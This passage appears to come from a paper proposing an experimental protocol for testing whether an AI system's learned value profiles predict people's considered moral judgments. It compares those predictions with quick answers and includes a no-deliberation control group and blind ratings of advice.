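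1. Participants answer the questionnaires, scenario questions or interview from which the system builds their profiles. The researchers then freeze the profiles.
2. For each person, the system predicts the considered answer to, say, 40 new cases and attaches a probability to each prediction. Nobody shows the participant these predictions.
3. Participants give quick answers to the 40 cases.
4. Over the next few weeks they return to each case with the relevant facts and the best arguments on each side. People who have not seen the predictions write this material, and its order varies at random. Participants then say what they think one should do.
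5. They answer again at least twice, some weeks apart, with the arguments in a different order.

In the last two steps, researchers must ask the person what she should do. They could also ask how comfortable she would be and what she would actually do, but they should score those answers separately.

If someone's considered answers to the same dilemma agree, the researchers can treat them as her settled view and count how often the profile predicted it. If her answers differ, she has no settled view on that dilemma, and the best the system can do is give a probability near one half. Leaving these cases out of the evaluation would make the system look better than it is, since users will bring it many such dilemmas.

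As in a fair test of iSAGE, the profile should predict a person's considered answer better than the majority answer, a guess from demographics or another person's profile does. The hardest comparison is with her own quick answer, which takes a few seconds to give. A profile that can't beat that answer adds nothing to what she already thinks, although it could still be useful when the system acts on her behalf and she isn't there to ask.

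Cases in which a person's quick and considered answers differ are especially informative, because a profile that has learned only the person's first reactions will get nearly all of these cases wrong. If 200 participants each judged 40 cases and their answers changed in 15 per cent of them, there would be 1,200 such cases, enough to see whether the profile does better than that. The researchers would also have to check that it wasn't predicting a change in every case, which would lower its accuracy on the other 6,800.

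Some of those changes would have happened without any reflection, so a second group should answer the same cases again without new facts or arguments. If 14 per cent of that group's answers reversed, as in Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong's study, and 20 per cent of the deliberating group's did, only about six percentage points could be attributed to deliberation.

After the last considered answers have been collected, the study could also test how strongly a user's approval indicates that the system has learned her values. Each participant would see advice based on her own profile for some new cases and advice based on a stranger's profile for others, without knowing which was which, and say how well each piece of advice reflected her values. If Flora rated the advice based on the stranger's profile as highly as the advice based on her own, her satisfaction with the system would be no evidence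 that it had learned her values.
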